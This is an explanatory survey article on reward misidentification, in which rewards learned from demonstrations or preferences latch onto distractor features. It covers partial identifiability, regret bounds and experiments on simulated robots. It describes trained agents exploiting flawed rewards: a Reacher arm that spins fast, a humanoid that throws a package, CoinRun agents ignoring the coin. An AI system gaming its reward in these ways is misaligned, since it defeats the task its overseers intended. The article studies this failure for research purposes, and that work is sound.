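# Reward misidentification: when a reward learned from demonstrations rewards the wrong feature

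## How is a reward learned from recorded behavior?

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error to maximize a numerical score called the reward. For many tasks nobody can write down the reward, so researchers fit it to recordings of people or robots doing the task, or to human judgments about which of two recordings is better. Reward misidentification occurs when the fitted reward agrees almost perfectly with these examples but depends on a feature that merely accompanied good behavior. A robot trained on that reward pursues the feature and fails at the task.

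Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, describe a robot arm that has to pick up a box big enough to store toys. To teach it what counts as good, an annotator compares pairs of recordings. In every pair, the arm takes a large red box in one recording and a small blue box in the other, and the annotator always prefers the large one because of its size. But because the large box is always red, a reward for redness fits the annotator's answers as well as a reward for size. If the arm later faces a large blue box beside a small red one, the learned reward may well be higher for choosing the small red one.

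### States, actions, policies and rewards

At each moment the robot is in a *state*: its joint angles and the positions of nearby objects, say, or just the current camera image. It takes an *action*, such as a motor command, which leads to the next state. A *policy* is the rule that picks actions from states, these days usually a neural network. A *trajectory* is one recorded run, the sequence of states and actions from start to end. The *reward function* r(s, a) gives a number for taking action a in state s. In the standard formulation, which Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, set out, the aim is to find the policy π with the highest expected total

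$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\,r(s_0, a_0) + \gamma\, r(s_1, a_1) + \gamma^{2}\, r(s_2, a_2) + \cdots\big]$$

where the subscripts count time steps and γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes later rewards count for less. The reward function therefore has to carry the whole definition of the task. Whatever it leaves out, the policy has no reason to do.

Writing a reward function by hand is hard. A good driver, for example, trades off speed, following distance, lane preference, frequency of lane changes and distance from the curb, among other things listed in Abbeel and Ng's (2017) encyclopedia entry *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A programmer would have to put an exact weight on each. Most drivers can show their weights by driving, even though few could state them. Inverse reinforcement learning uses such demonstrations to infer the reward. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement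 learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defines it as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behavior, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and learns behavior.

A simpler option, behavioral cloning, skips the reward and trains the policy to copy the demonstrator's actions. The argument for learning a reward instead is that it should carry over to situations the demonstrator never met. Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". That holds only for the right reward, which behavior alone does not identify. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes that several reward functions can make the same policy optimal.

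The algorithm in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) may never find the expert's reward, but it still produces a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert under that reward. This result assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features known in advance. A neural network that computes a reward from raw camera images isn't restricted to such a list, so it can use color as easily as size.

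### Three routes from fixed data to a reward

**Separating demonstrations from other behavior.** Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, start with two piles of recordings: a small pile of demonstrations and a large pile of unlabeled runs of mixed quality. They train a classifier R, a network whose output lies between 0 and 1, to tell the piles apart. Training minimizes

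$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim D_E}[-\log R(s)] + \mathbb{E}_{s \sim D_U}[-\log(1 - R(s))]$$

where D_E is the set of demonstrations and D_U the set of unlabeled runs. The left-hand term grows when R gives a low score to a state from a demonstration, and the right-hand term grows when R gives a high score to a state from an unlabeled run. The output of R then serves as the reward. Żołna and colleagues attached it to every recorded step in both piles and trained a policy on the result. On four block-handling tasks with a simulated arm, these policies earned returns 20 to 100% higher than policies that copied the recorded actions, so the route can work well.

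The loss depends only on which pile a state came from, so the classifier can learn to separate the piles by success or by anything else that happens to differ between them, such as a change of lighting between recording sessions. In one variant of their method, Żołna and colleagues guarded against this by adding a constraint that the classifier should not be able to separate the piles using the first ten observations of a run, when the robot has not yet done anything of consequence. The loss also pushes the scores of many good states toward 0, because about a quarter of the 8,000 runs for each task succeeded but only 161 to 298 of them went into the demonstration pile. The default version of the method corrects for this by reweighting the loss.

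**Fitting preference labels.** Here a person looks at two trajectories and says which is better. No one has to demonstrate the task or put a number on anything. The usual tool for turning such answers into a reward is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, apply it to trajectories: the probability that a person prefers trajectory B to trajectory A is

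$$P(B \text{ preferred to } A) = \frac{e^{r(\tau_B)}}{e^{r(\tau_A)} + e^{r(\tau_B)}}$$

Here τ is a trajectory, and r(τ) is its total reward, the sum of r(s, a) over all its steps. The exponential turns each total into a positive number, and the fraction is B's share of their sum. If the totals are equal, the probability that the annotator prefers B is one half. If B's total is higher by 1, the probability is about 0.73, and if it is higher by 3, about 0.95. The model allows for an annotator who sometimes picks the worse run, mostly when the two are close. The probability depends only on the difference between the totals, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change it.

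Fitting adjusts the parameters of r to maximize the probability of the answers people gave, multiplied over all labeled pairs. This is equivalent to minimizing a cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for classifiers. Each label applies to a whole trajectory and does not identify which step or property of the scene accounts for it. Hwang and colleagues note that each comparison supplies at most one bit of information.

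In the box example, suppose a reward gives a trajectory 5 points if the box is red and 0 if it is blue. For each pair in the training data, the formula gives the annotator's actual choice a probability of about 0.993. A reward that gives 5 points for a large box and 0 for a small one yields the same probability on every pair. The two rewards therefore have the same loss, and which one training produces depends on whether the network learns color or size more easily.

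**Labeling frames by their position.** Take a video of a robot doing a task successfully and number its frames from 1 to T. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, give frame t of an expert demonstration the progress label

$$p_t = t/T$$

and train a model to predict that label from the video and a written instruction. Halfway through the video the label is 0.5, whatever the frame shows. The output is a progress reward, a running score of how far the task has advanced, which gives a robot feedback long before it finishes.

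The labels need no human annotation, which matters at the scale of Robometer's dataset of over a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot. They rest on the assumption, stated by Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, that later states are closer to completion than earlier ones. This is mostly true in a successful demonstration. In a failed attempt, the robot may drop the cup and start again, so t/T is not a meaningful measure of progress. Robometer's training therefore adds comparisons between whole trajectories, which can also use failures. The assumption also makes time and progress nearly indistinguishable in the training data. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, observe that such models are commonly tested by checking whether later frames score higher, a test that any score rising with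 time also passes.

### What "offline" means

All three routes can run offline, meaning that the reward is fitted to a fixed set of recordings and labels. Training then has two stages, first fitting the reward, then freezing it and training a policy to maximize it. The policy may learn from the same stored recordings, as in the work of Żołna and colleagues, or it may practice in a simulator or on a real robot, with the frozen reward scoring its behavior.

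Generative adversarial imitation learning trains a similar classifier but keeps generating new trajectories for it to classify. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes HIL-SERL, whose developers add examples to correct their success classifier's errors, and VICE, which retrains its classifier on states the policy has just visited. Such methods can produce counterexamples that show where the learned reward is wrong. They also require running half-trained policies, which can be slow and expensive on a physical robot. Avoiding those runs is the main attraction of working offline, but it brings what *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) calls "the inability to explore counterfactual behaviors" that the demonstrations do not contain. In the box example, no recording shows the arm taking a large blue box.

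### The definition of reward misidentification

Tien and colleagues divide what a reward model can observe into causal features, on which the true reward depends, and nuisance variables, on which it does not. The true reward is the score that reflects the task as intended, which researchers can usually compute in a simulator but not in a real kitchen. Nuisance variables that correlate with good behavior in the data are also called distractor features. In the box example, size is the causal feature and color is a distractor. They define reward misidentification as occurring when a learned reward has low test error, but a policy optimized for it with reinforcement learning performs poorly under the true reward. Distractors typically cause this, though a model can also go wrong by combining causal features incorrectly.

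Reward misidentification occurs when a learned reward has low test error but the policy trained on it performs poorly. A reward with high test error is a bad fit, which more data or a larger network might fix. Poor performance could also mean that reinforcement learning failed to find a good policy for a sound reward. To rule that out, Tien and colleagues also check how the learned reward scores a policy trained on the true reward. If the learned reward gives the bad policy the higher score, the problem is the reward rather than the optimization. They found this pattern on three simulated robot tasks.

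A learned reward can do well on a held-out test set and still train a bad policy. The test set usually comes from the same collection as the training set, so the same correlations hold in both, and the test cannot expose a reward that relies on them. Optimization then moves the policy toward the states that score highest, including states that appear nowhere in the recordings, where no data ties the learned reward to the true one. The policy can therefore exploit errors that were harmless on recorded behavior.

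Optimization can do harm just by making some of the robot's existing behaviors more common. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, measured this on a simulated robot that had to open the middle one of several drawers, with Robometer as the frozen reward. Before any optimization, Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. When the robot had failed by opening the wrong drawer, the figure was only 54%, close to chance. Wrong-drawer runs made up about a sixth of all failures, so they had little effect on the overall figure. Training on Robometer's score raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. The same training on the simulator's own measure of task completion raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error.

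The explanation that Luo and colleagues offer is short. When training penalizes a policy for drifting away from its starting point π₀, the best policy it can reach is

$$\pi^*(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\,\exp(r(\tau)/\beta)$$

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Each run keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its score. An outcome becomes more common if it scores above the runs it can replace. It does not have to outscore success. Opening the wrong drawer looks like progress, and most other failures look like nothing much, so wrong-drawer runs crowd them out. Since success rose as well, this is a milder fault than the one Tien and colleagues define, but the cause is the same: accuracy on a fixed sample says little about the cases that optimization will multiply.

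### Related failures

Reward misidentification usually comes from causal confusion, a broader problem in which a model relies on a correlate of the cause instead of the cause itself. Causal confusion also occurs in policies learned without a reward. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive by copying a human from images that include the dashboard. The network learns to brake when the brake light on the dashboard is on, though braking causes the light to turn on. It has low training error but drives badly.

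In goal misgeneralization, the agent learns the wrong goal even though the reward is correct throughout training. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on the video game CoinRun, rewarding them only for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agents generally ignored it and ran on to the end. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, define the term to require correct feedback during training, whereas a misidentified reward gives wrong feedback. A perfect learned reward would therefore not rule out goal misgeneralization, since reinforcement learning can still fail because of spurious correlations during training, as Tien and colleagues note.

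Specification gaming is the exploitation of a reward that was written rather than learned. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) shows a humanoid robot that should push a package gently to a target. Under reward code from Eureka, a system in which a language model writes the reward function, the robot threw the package to the target instead. Because that reward is readable code, somebody can find the omission and add the missing term. A learned reward is a large set of network weights, so nobody can discover that it rewards the color red just by reading it.

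## Why can the data not separate the goal from its correlates?

A model with two weights is enough to work out whether training on the box example produces a reward for size or for redness.

### A reward with two weights

Let the reward for picking up a box be

$$r = a\cdot\text{size} + b\cdot\text{color}$$

where a and b are the weights to learn. In every training pair the preferred box is ahead by 1 unit in size and by 3 units in color. The 3 stands for a more conspicuous feature: a change from blue to red alters every pixel of the box, while a change in size alters only the pixels near its edges. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the loss on a pair is log(1 + e^(−z)), where z = a + 3b is the gap between the two scores.

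Gradient descent starts from a = b = 0 and changes both weights in small steps that lower the loss. The step for each weight equals the pair's difference in that feature times a factor common to both weights. Every step therefore raises b by three times as much as a, so b = 3a throughout training. The gap on a training pair is then 10a, which is positive from the first step on. Accuracy is 100% on the training pairs and on any held-out pairs from the same collection.

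If the colors are swapped, so that the large box is blue and the small one red, the large box is still ahead by 1 in size but behind by 3 in color, and the gap becomes a − 3b = −8a. The model gets every such pair wrong, and it becomes more confident in the wrong answer with training. When a = 0.5 and b = 1.5, it gives the annotator's choice a probability of 0.993 on a training pair and 0.018 on a swapped one.

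Longer training does not help. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that, with this loss and no penalty on the weights, a linear model that can classify all its data correctly converges to the max-margin direction, the one that gives the widest gap for a given total size of the weights. Here that direction is b = 3a. More data of the same kind does not help either, because a million identical pairs have the same average gradient as one. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) call this outcome "reward confusion" in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*.

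### When a few pairs break the correlation

Suppose that 5 pairs in 100 have swapped colors and that the annotator still picks the large box. Add a penalty on large weights, a standard form of regularization that keeps a model from fitting noise. The quantity to minimize is

$$0.95\log\!\big(1+e^{-(a+3b)}\big) + 0.05\log\!\big(1+e^{-(a-3b)}\big) + 0.05\,(a^2+b^2)$$

and its minimum is at a = 0.921 and b = 0.615. The gap on a swapped pair is a − 3b = −0.92, so the model still gets all five wrong. It is right on the other 95, and 95% would look like a good result to anyone who expects annotators to slip now and then.

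The penalty favors color because one unit of weight on color widens the gap on an ordinary pair by 3, while one unit on size widens it by only 1. To get the swapped pairs right, the model would need a weight on size, a, more than three times its weight on color, b, and the added penalty would outweigh the gain from correcting the five mistakes. The fit gets them right only if the penalty coefficient drops below about 0.0166, a third of its value here. At the original coefficient, 10 swapped pairs in 100 would still be too few, but 12 would be enough.

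Without the penalty, the swapped pairs win in the end. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, analyze this setting in general form, with a reliable feature worth 1 and an unreliable one worth B that agrees with the label in a fraction p of cases. The weight on the unreliable feature stops changing at

$$b = \frac{1}{2B}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

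which is about 0.49 for B = 3 and p = 0.95. Meanwhile a grows without limit, so color's share of the score shrinks to zero and every pair comes out right.

This happens slowly. Nagarajan and colleagues show that the ratio of the two contributions shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is training time, and that it shrinks more slowly the stronger the correlation. Early in training all pairs have nearly the same loss, so the 95 outweigh the 5 swapped pairs and b rises quickly. Later the gradients are small, so the mistake takes far longer to correct than it took to make. In the box example, with a learning rate of 0.1, b first climbs to nearly 0.8, and the swapped pairs are ranked correctly only after a little over 200 steps. Until then accuracy stays at 95%, so anyone who stops training when it levels off keeps the reward for redness.

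| Training pairs | Training | a | b | Gap on an ordinary pair | Gap on a swapped pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None swapped | No penalty, stopped at a = 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 5 | −4 |
| 5 in 100 swapped | Penalty 0.05(a² + b²), to the minimum | 0.92 | 0.61 | 2.8 | −0.92 |
| 5 in 100 swapped | No penalty, without limit | grows forever | 0.49 | grows | grows |

To check for the same effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues built a control dataset in which an added spurious feature agreed with the label exactly half the time. They then copied the agreeing examples until those outnumbered the others ten to one, which changed the balance without adding new images. Networks trained on the unbalanced set relied more on the spurious feature, both on handwritten digits and on small color photographs.

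The last row of the table is also easier than most real problems, because one number, size, separates all the pairs. With images, a classifier that fits every example from the reliable features alone needs weights that grow with the number of examples. It can use smaller weights if it relies on the spurious feature for the majority and uses the reliable features only for the few exceptions. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the max-margin classifier uses this solution when the difference in weight size is large enough. In such cases the classifier still relies on the spurious feature even after unlimited training without a penalty.

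A held-out test set may not help in choosing the penalty. It would in the two-weight example, where accuracy jumps from 95% to 100% once the penalty is light enough. But Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, prove a different result for linear regression with many noisy features. With no penalty and enough data, the fitted model does not rely on the spurious features on average. A small penalty creates the reliance. As the penalty grows, test error falls at first, because the spurious features help to predict labels on data from the same source. Under their conditions, reliance is above zero and still rising with the penalty at the point where test error is lowest, so choosing the penalty by test error produces a model that uses spurious features such as the background.

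Removing the penalty does not stop large networks from relying on shortcuts. Bombari and Mondelli show that a model built on random nonlinear features, with far more parameters than examples, behaves like linear regression with a penalty even when none is added. A two-layer network they trained on colored digits without a penalty still relied on color. *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) proves that a different penalty, L1, which pushes many weights to exactly zero, can amplify a shortcut.

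Size and color are both plain numbers in the toy reward, but the real goal is often more complicated than its correlates. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) covers a two-layer network trained on data whose true label is the exclusive-or of two inputs, which no weighted sum can express, while a simple linear feature is correlated with that label. The spurious feature competes with the true one during training and eventually suppresses it. When the correlation is at its strongest, the spurious feature always dominates. A goal such as "opened the drawer that the instruction named" is closer to the exclusive-or than to a weighted sum.

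### Ambiguity that leaves the best policy alone

Not every difference between a learned reward and the true one matters. Doubling a reward doubles every policy's total and leaves their order unchanged, and the same holds for any positive factor. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a much larger family of harmless changes. Give each state s any number Φ(s), its *potential*, and on each step from s to s′ add

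$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward. Over a whole run the additions cancel in pairs. The term γΦ(s₁) from the first step meets −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and so on, until only −Φ(s₀) is left. The starting state s₀ does not depend on the policy, so every policy's total shifts by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. The individual rewards can look completely different.

Programmers use this trick, potential-based shaping, to give a learner hints along the way. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, include a case in which hints went wrong. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated bicycle and rewarded it for driving toward the goal, but did not punish it for driving away. The bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point, because it earned reward during the part of each lap that brought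 it closer to the goal. A potential fixes this, since the bicycle then loses as much reward by moving away as it earned by moving closer. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, potential-based shaping and positive scaling are the only changes of this kind guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged.

Adding a constant to the reward of every step is safe if runs never end, because it amounts to shaping with the same potential in every state. If runs can end early, a positive constant rewards the policy for prolonging them, and a negative one rewards it for cutting them short.

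Unlike the harmless changes to a reward, replacing size with color can change which choice is best. Suppose the arm faces a large blue box beside a small red one. Both choices start from the same state, so shaping adds the same amount to both totals, and the large box still has the higher total. A reward for red gives the small box the higher total. An annotator's comparison of the two choices would show which reward is right, so the data are ambiguous only because they contain no such pair.

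Ambiguity about the reward that is harmless in one environment can become harmful when the environment changes. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) shows this for reward shaping. Demonstrations from an optimal agent generally cannot separate a shaped reward from the original, and the two may stop being equivalent when the dynamics change, meaning that the same action has different effects. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove a stronger version for rewards that may depend on the state an action leads to, in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*.

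Suppose an action leads to state A or state B with equal probability and the true reward is 1 either way. A learned reward of 101 for A and −99 for B has the same average, so both rewards lead to the same choice of actions. Now suppose a motor is changed and the robot reaches A 60% of the time. The true average is still 1, but the learned one is 21. Skalse and colleagues show that shifting reward between outcomes in this way can give the learned average any value at all, for every action whose effects have changed. A reward fitted in a simulator that differs slightly from the real robot is therefore not guaranteed to be accurate on the real robot, at least when the data can't rule out such shifts. Data that depend on the reward only through its long-run averages, including demonstrations from an optimal expert, can never rule them out.

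### What unlimited data would settle

Skalse and colleagues' main question is how much ambiguity would remain if the data never ran out. They treat each source of data as a function that takes a reward and returns the data it would generate. If two rewards generate identical data, no amount of that data can separate them. The reward is then only *partially identifiable*: the data narrow it down to a class of rewards and no further. This is harmless for a given use if every reward in the class leads to the same result, such as the same best policy. What remains open depends on the source:

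| Source of data, in unlimited supply | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons between any two possible segments of behavior | Rewards for steps that can never happen |
| Noisy comparisons between whole runs | Shaping with equal potential in all starting states; rewards for steps no run can reach |
| Error-free comparisons between whole runs | At least all of that, and positive scaling |
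| Demonstrations by an expert who usually but not always takes the better action | Shaping; the spread of reward over an action's possible outcomes; rewards for steps no run can reach |
| Demonstrations by an optimal expert | More still, including most of the reward in states the expert never visits |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, noisy answers are more informative than error-free ones because the error rate depends on how far apart two runs' total rewards are. If annotators prefer run B to run A 90% of the time, B's total is higher by about 2.2, and if they do so 60% of the time, by about 0.4. An annotator who never errs reveals only which run is better. This matters when outcomes are uncertain, because a ranking alone does not determine whether a sure second-best result beats a gamble between the best and the worst. The advantage depends on annotators erring exactly as the model assumes,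 which real people do only roughly.

Shaping shifts a run's total reward by −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, so it can reverse the ranking of two runs that start in different states. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proves that, when runs go on forever, shaping preserves every preference between sets of runs if and only if the sets have the same distribution of starting states. Comparisons across different starts can therefore detect shaping that comparisons from a single start would miss.

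By the first row of the table, unlimited noisy comparisons would rule out the reward for redness. That does not prevent the robot's error, because "unlimited" here means that annotators compare every possible pair of segments many times, including pairs with a large blue box. A million more videos from the same collection would not add a single such pair. Skalse and colleagues leave open how much a finite dataset reveals, and the box example is part of that open question. Since comparisons could determine the reward well enough in theory, the fault is in which comparisons someone collected, and people can fix that.

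Demonstrations have a harder limit. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, give a simple case: if an agent moves from A to B, it may like B or dislike A. For an agent that maximizes reward while keeping its actions somewhat random, they set out a formula for every reward that would produce a given policy π:

$$r_t(s,a) = \log \pi_t(a\mid s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\nu_{t+1}(s')] + \nu_t(s)$$

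where the function ν, which gives the value of each state at each time, can be anything that is zero at the end of the run. Each choice of ν gives another reward that explains the behavior perfectly, so there are infinitely many. A demonstrator who is still learning may reveal even less. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows that if all one knows about such a learner is that its average shortfall vanishes with time, its behavior reveals the preferred action in each state and, in general, nothing about how the other actions compare.

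An algorithm that returns a single reward therefore has to break the tie by some rule. Some methods pick the reward that makes the demonstrated behavior beat the alternatives by the widest margin, and others pick the one that makes the demonstrations most probable. Shehab and colleagues pick the one that changes least often over time, or that needs the fewest features. These rules are sensible, but none uses information about causes. A rule that favors simple rewards would choose redness whenever redness is simpler than size.

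Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add that when several rewards fit the demonstrations equally well, how much this matters depends on what the learned reward is used for. A wrong reward is acceptable for imitating the demonstrator if the imitation is good, but not for finding out what the demonstrator values.

Recent work keeps the whole set of compatible rewards instead of choosing one. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) start from several imperfect demonstrators, each with a stated limit on how far its behavior may fall short of the best. Each demonstrator rules out the rewards under which its behavior would fall short by more than its limit, and the *feasible set* consists of the rewards that no demonstrator rules out. Adding a demonstrator can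 shrink this set but cannot enlarge it.

Kim and colleagues prove that the feasible set strictly shrinks if the newcomer spends enough time on state–action pairs that nobody has visited and has a tight enough limit. If the data already cover 100 pairs and the newcomer spends 20% of its time on new ones, a limit below 0.002 suffices when rewards are scaled to add up to 1 across all pairs. In the box example, the feasible set contains the size reward, the color reward and every mixture of the two with positive weights. More demonstrators who take the large red box do not shrink this set, but a single good demonstrator who takes a large blue box over a small red one removes the color reward.

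The feasible set can also include useless rewards. A reward that is equal for every state and action makes all behavior optimal, so no demonstration can contradict it. Kim and colleagues need extra rules to exclude it. They also show that two standard methods that return a single reward, one based on probabilities of behavior and one on rankings, can stay wrong by a fixed amount on datasets where the feasible set comes arbitrarily close to the right answer. Their guarantees assume that the stated limits are true, and for human demonstrators someone has to guess those limits.

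### Low error, high regret

The color reward is completely wrong on pairs that the data omit. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) shows that even when the data omit nothing, a reward with a small error on them need not be safe. The paper assumes that the environment has finitely many states and actions, that the error is an exact average over the data distribution instead of an estimate from a sample, and that the optimizer finds an optimal policy for the learned reward. So neither sampling noise nor a weak optimizer can cause a failure.

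They measure error as the average difference between the learned and the true reward, divided by the true reward's range, and harm as *regret*, which is 0 for the best possible policy and 1 for the worst.

The proof starts with a high-regret policy whose state–action pairs together make up less than a fraction ε of the data. It sets the learned reward to the true reward's maximum on those pairs and to the true reward everywhere else. The policy then earns the maximum learned reward at every step, so no policy can score higher, and an optimizer may well return it. The learned reward is wrong on less than a fraction ε of the data, by at most the full range of the true reward, so its average error, as a fraction of that range, is below ε.

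Collecting better data doesn't always prevent this. Suppose the environment offers more than 1/ε bad policies, no two of which share a state–action pair. Their shares of the data add up to at most 1, so at least one of them has a share below ε, no matter how we collect the data. For an error of 1%, 101 such policies are enough. When the task is a single choice among many actions, each bad action counts as a separate policy.

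If every state–action pair appears in the data, a small enough average error still ensures low regret, because a large mistake on any one pair would raise the average. How small depends on the rarest pair. If that pair makes up a millionth of the data, the average error has to be well below a millionth before this argument gives any assurance, and no robot reward learned from camera images comes near that. The theorem also proves only that a bad reward with low error exists, not that training will find it. How likely training is to find one depends on the network and the training method. The two-weight example gives some reason to worry, since plain gradient descent found a bad reward there.

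Fluri and colleagues find that similar problems persist when training penalizes the policy for drifting from its starting point. The formula that Luo and colleagues use for such training helps explain why. Suppose a bad outcome occurs in 1 of 10,000 runs of the starting policy, and the learned reward scores it 14β above all other outcomes, where β is again the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the starting policy's runs, the error is only 0.0014β. But training multiplies the bad outcome's frequency relative to other outcomes by e¹⁴, about 1.2 million, so it then occurs in more than 99% of runs.

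## How can a reward pass its tests and still train a bad policy?

Fluri and colleagues proved that bad rewards with low error exist, but their proof doesn't show whether ordinary training ever produces one. *A Study of Causal Confusion in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien and colleagues, posted in 2022 and presented in 2023 at ICLR, a machine learning conference) showed that it does on simulated robots. This was the first systematic study of causal confusion in learned rewards. Earlier evidence consisted of anecdotes from Atari games, toy navigation problems and language models.

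### The experiment

In simulation the true reward is a formula that a program can evaluate at every step, so Tien and colleagues could check every learned reward against it. In their Reacher task, a two-jointed arm has to bring its fingertip to a target. The true reward at each step is

$$r = -\lVert \text{fingertip} - \text{target} \rVert - \lVert \text{action} \rVert^2$$

The first term is the remaining distance. The second penalizes effort, since an action here is a pair of torques, one for each joint. In Feeding, a robot arm has to spoon pieces of food into a patient's mouth. The true reward combines the spoon's distance from the mouth, the effort, the food that lands in the mouth or on the floor, and a further score that depends partly on how hard the robot presses on the patient. In Itch Scratching, the robot has to scratch a given spot on a person's arm repeatedly.

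Tien and colleagues made the recordings by training an expert policy on the true reward and then adding random actions. At each step, the robot took a random action instead of the expert's with probability ε, which ranged from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. The largest collection had 324 runs, which form 324 × 323 / 2 = 52,326 pairs, and they used the true reward to decide which run in each pair was better. Smaller collections of 40 and 120 runs gave 780 and 7,140 pairs. Recordings taken from a policy at successive stages of its training, another common method, gave about the same results.

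These conditions were favorable because the labels had no errors, the recordings ranged from excellent to very poor, and the reward model's inputs included everything needed to work out the true reward.

The reward model was a small neural network with two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. It took a list of numbers describing one step (13 in Reacher, 40 in Feeding and 42 in Itch Scratching) and output the reward for that step. Tien and colleagues fitted it to the labels with the Bradley–Terry model. They put a mild penalty on large weights and stopped training after ten passes through the data without improvement on a separate validation set. Both are standard practice, and the two-weight model still rewarded redness under each. They then froze the network and trained a new policy on its output for a million steps with each of three random seeds. For comparison, they trained a policy in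 the same way on the true reward.

### High accuracy, low success

The table gives the results for the largest collection. Accuracy is the share of 1,770 pairs, drawn from 60 runs not used in training, in which the learned reward gave the better run the higher total. In cells with two numbers, the left is for the policy trained on the learned reward and the right is for the policy trained on the true reward.

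| Task | Test accuracy | Success rate | Total true reward | Total learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.966 | 0.100 / 0.827 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 45.0 / 3.4 |
| Feeding | 0.976 | 0.603 / 0.990 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 277.2 / 124.0 |
| Itch Scratching | 0.928 | 0.013 / 0.970 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 16.6 / 10.3 |

The accuracy is high partly because most of the test pairs are easy. If each of the six noise levels has the same number of runs, only about one pair in six compares two runs with equal noise. In the rest, the robot acted more randomly in one run than in the other, so any feature that correlates with flailing will usually identify the better run.

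A policy can do badly because its reward is wrong or because reinforcement learning failed to find the behavior that a sound reward favors. The last column of the table distinguishes between these explanations. If the reward were sound and the training weak, the good policy would have the higher learned reward. Instead, the bad policy has the higher learned reward on every task. In Feeding, the policy trained on the learned reward scores 277 points under it, and the good policy scores 124, so a stronger training algorithm would not have settled on the good policy.

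The check can also trace the failure to reinforcement learning instead of the reward, as it did on HalfCheetah, a simulated animal that has to run forward. With 52,326 pairs, the learned reward reached a validation accuracy of 0.997, but the policy trained on it succeeded 33% of the time, against 86% for the policy trained on the true reward. The learned reward gave 816 points to the policy trained on the true reward and only 191 to its own, so it ranked the two correctly. With only 780 pairs, the HalfCheetah reward was misidentified. Tien and colleagues attribute the improvement with more data to the simplicity of the task, since the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which was one of the inputs.

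On the three main tasks, more data helped much less. Going from 780 pairs to 52,326 raised success from 0.040 to 0.100 in Reacher, from 0.000 to 0.013 in Itch Scratching, and from 0.057 to 0.603 in Feeding. Although Reacher's success rate rose, its policy's true reward fell from −13.3 with the smallest collection to −42.7 with the largest. The largest collection had 67 times as many pairs as the smallest, but they came from only eight times as many runs, all generated the same way. On Lunar Lander, a further task, the learned reward scored the policy trained on it above the good policy at every collection size. Even with the most data, that policy earned −747 under the true reward, while the good policy earned 179.

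### What the rewards had picked up

To find out what a reward depended on, Tien and colleagues computed its gradient, which measures how much the output changes when each input changes slightly. They also looked at how much each input varied while the policy ran.

The Reacher policy folded its arm and spun it very fast. The learned reward had ranked a folded arm below one that reached the target, and it was 96.6% accurate on such varied comparisons. But it also rose slightly with the angular velocity of the joints, which plays no part in the true reward. Suppose a reward subtracts 1 point per step for each unit of distance from the target and adds 0.02 for each unit of angular velocity. If the joints in the recordings never turn faster than 5 units, velocity adds at most 0.1 per step and hardly affects the ranking of any pair. A policy that spins the arm at 200 units gains 4 points per step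 from velocity and loses only 1 by staying a whole unit away from the target. In the same way, the Reacher reward's velocity weight did no harm at the speeds in the recordings but outweighed everything else when the policy spun the arm faster than in any recording.

The same reward also had the wrong sign on one coordinate of the gap between fingertip and target, and it rewarded torque at one joint, which the true reward penalizes.

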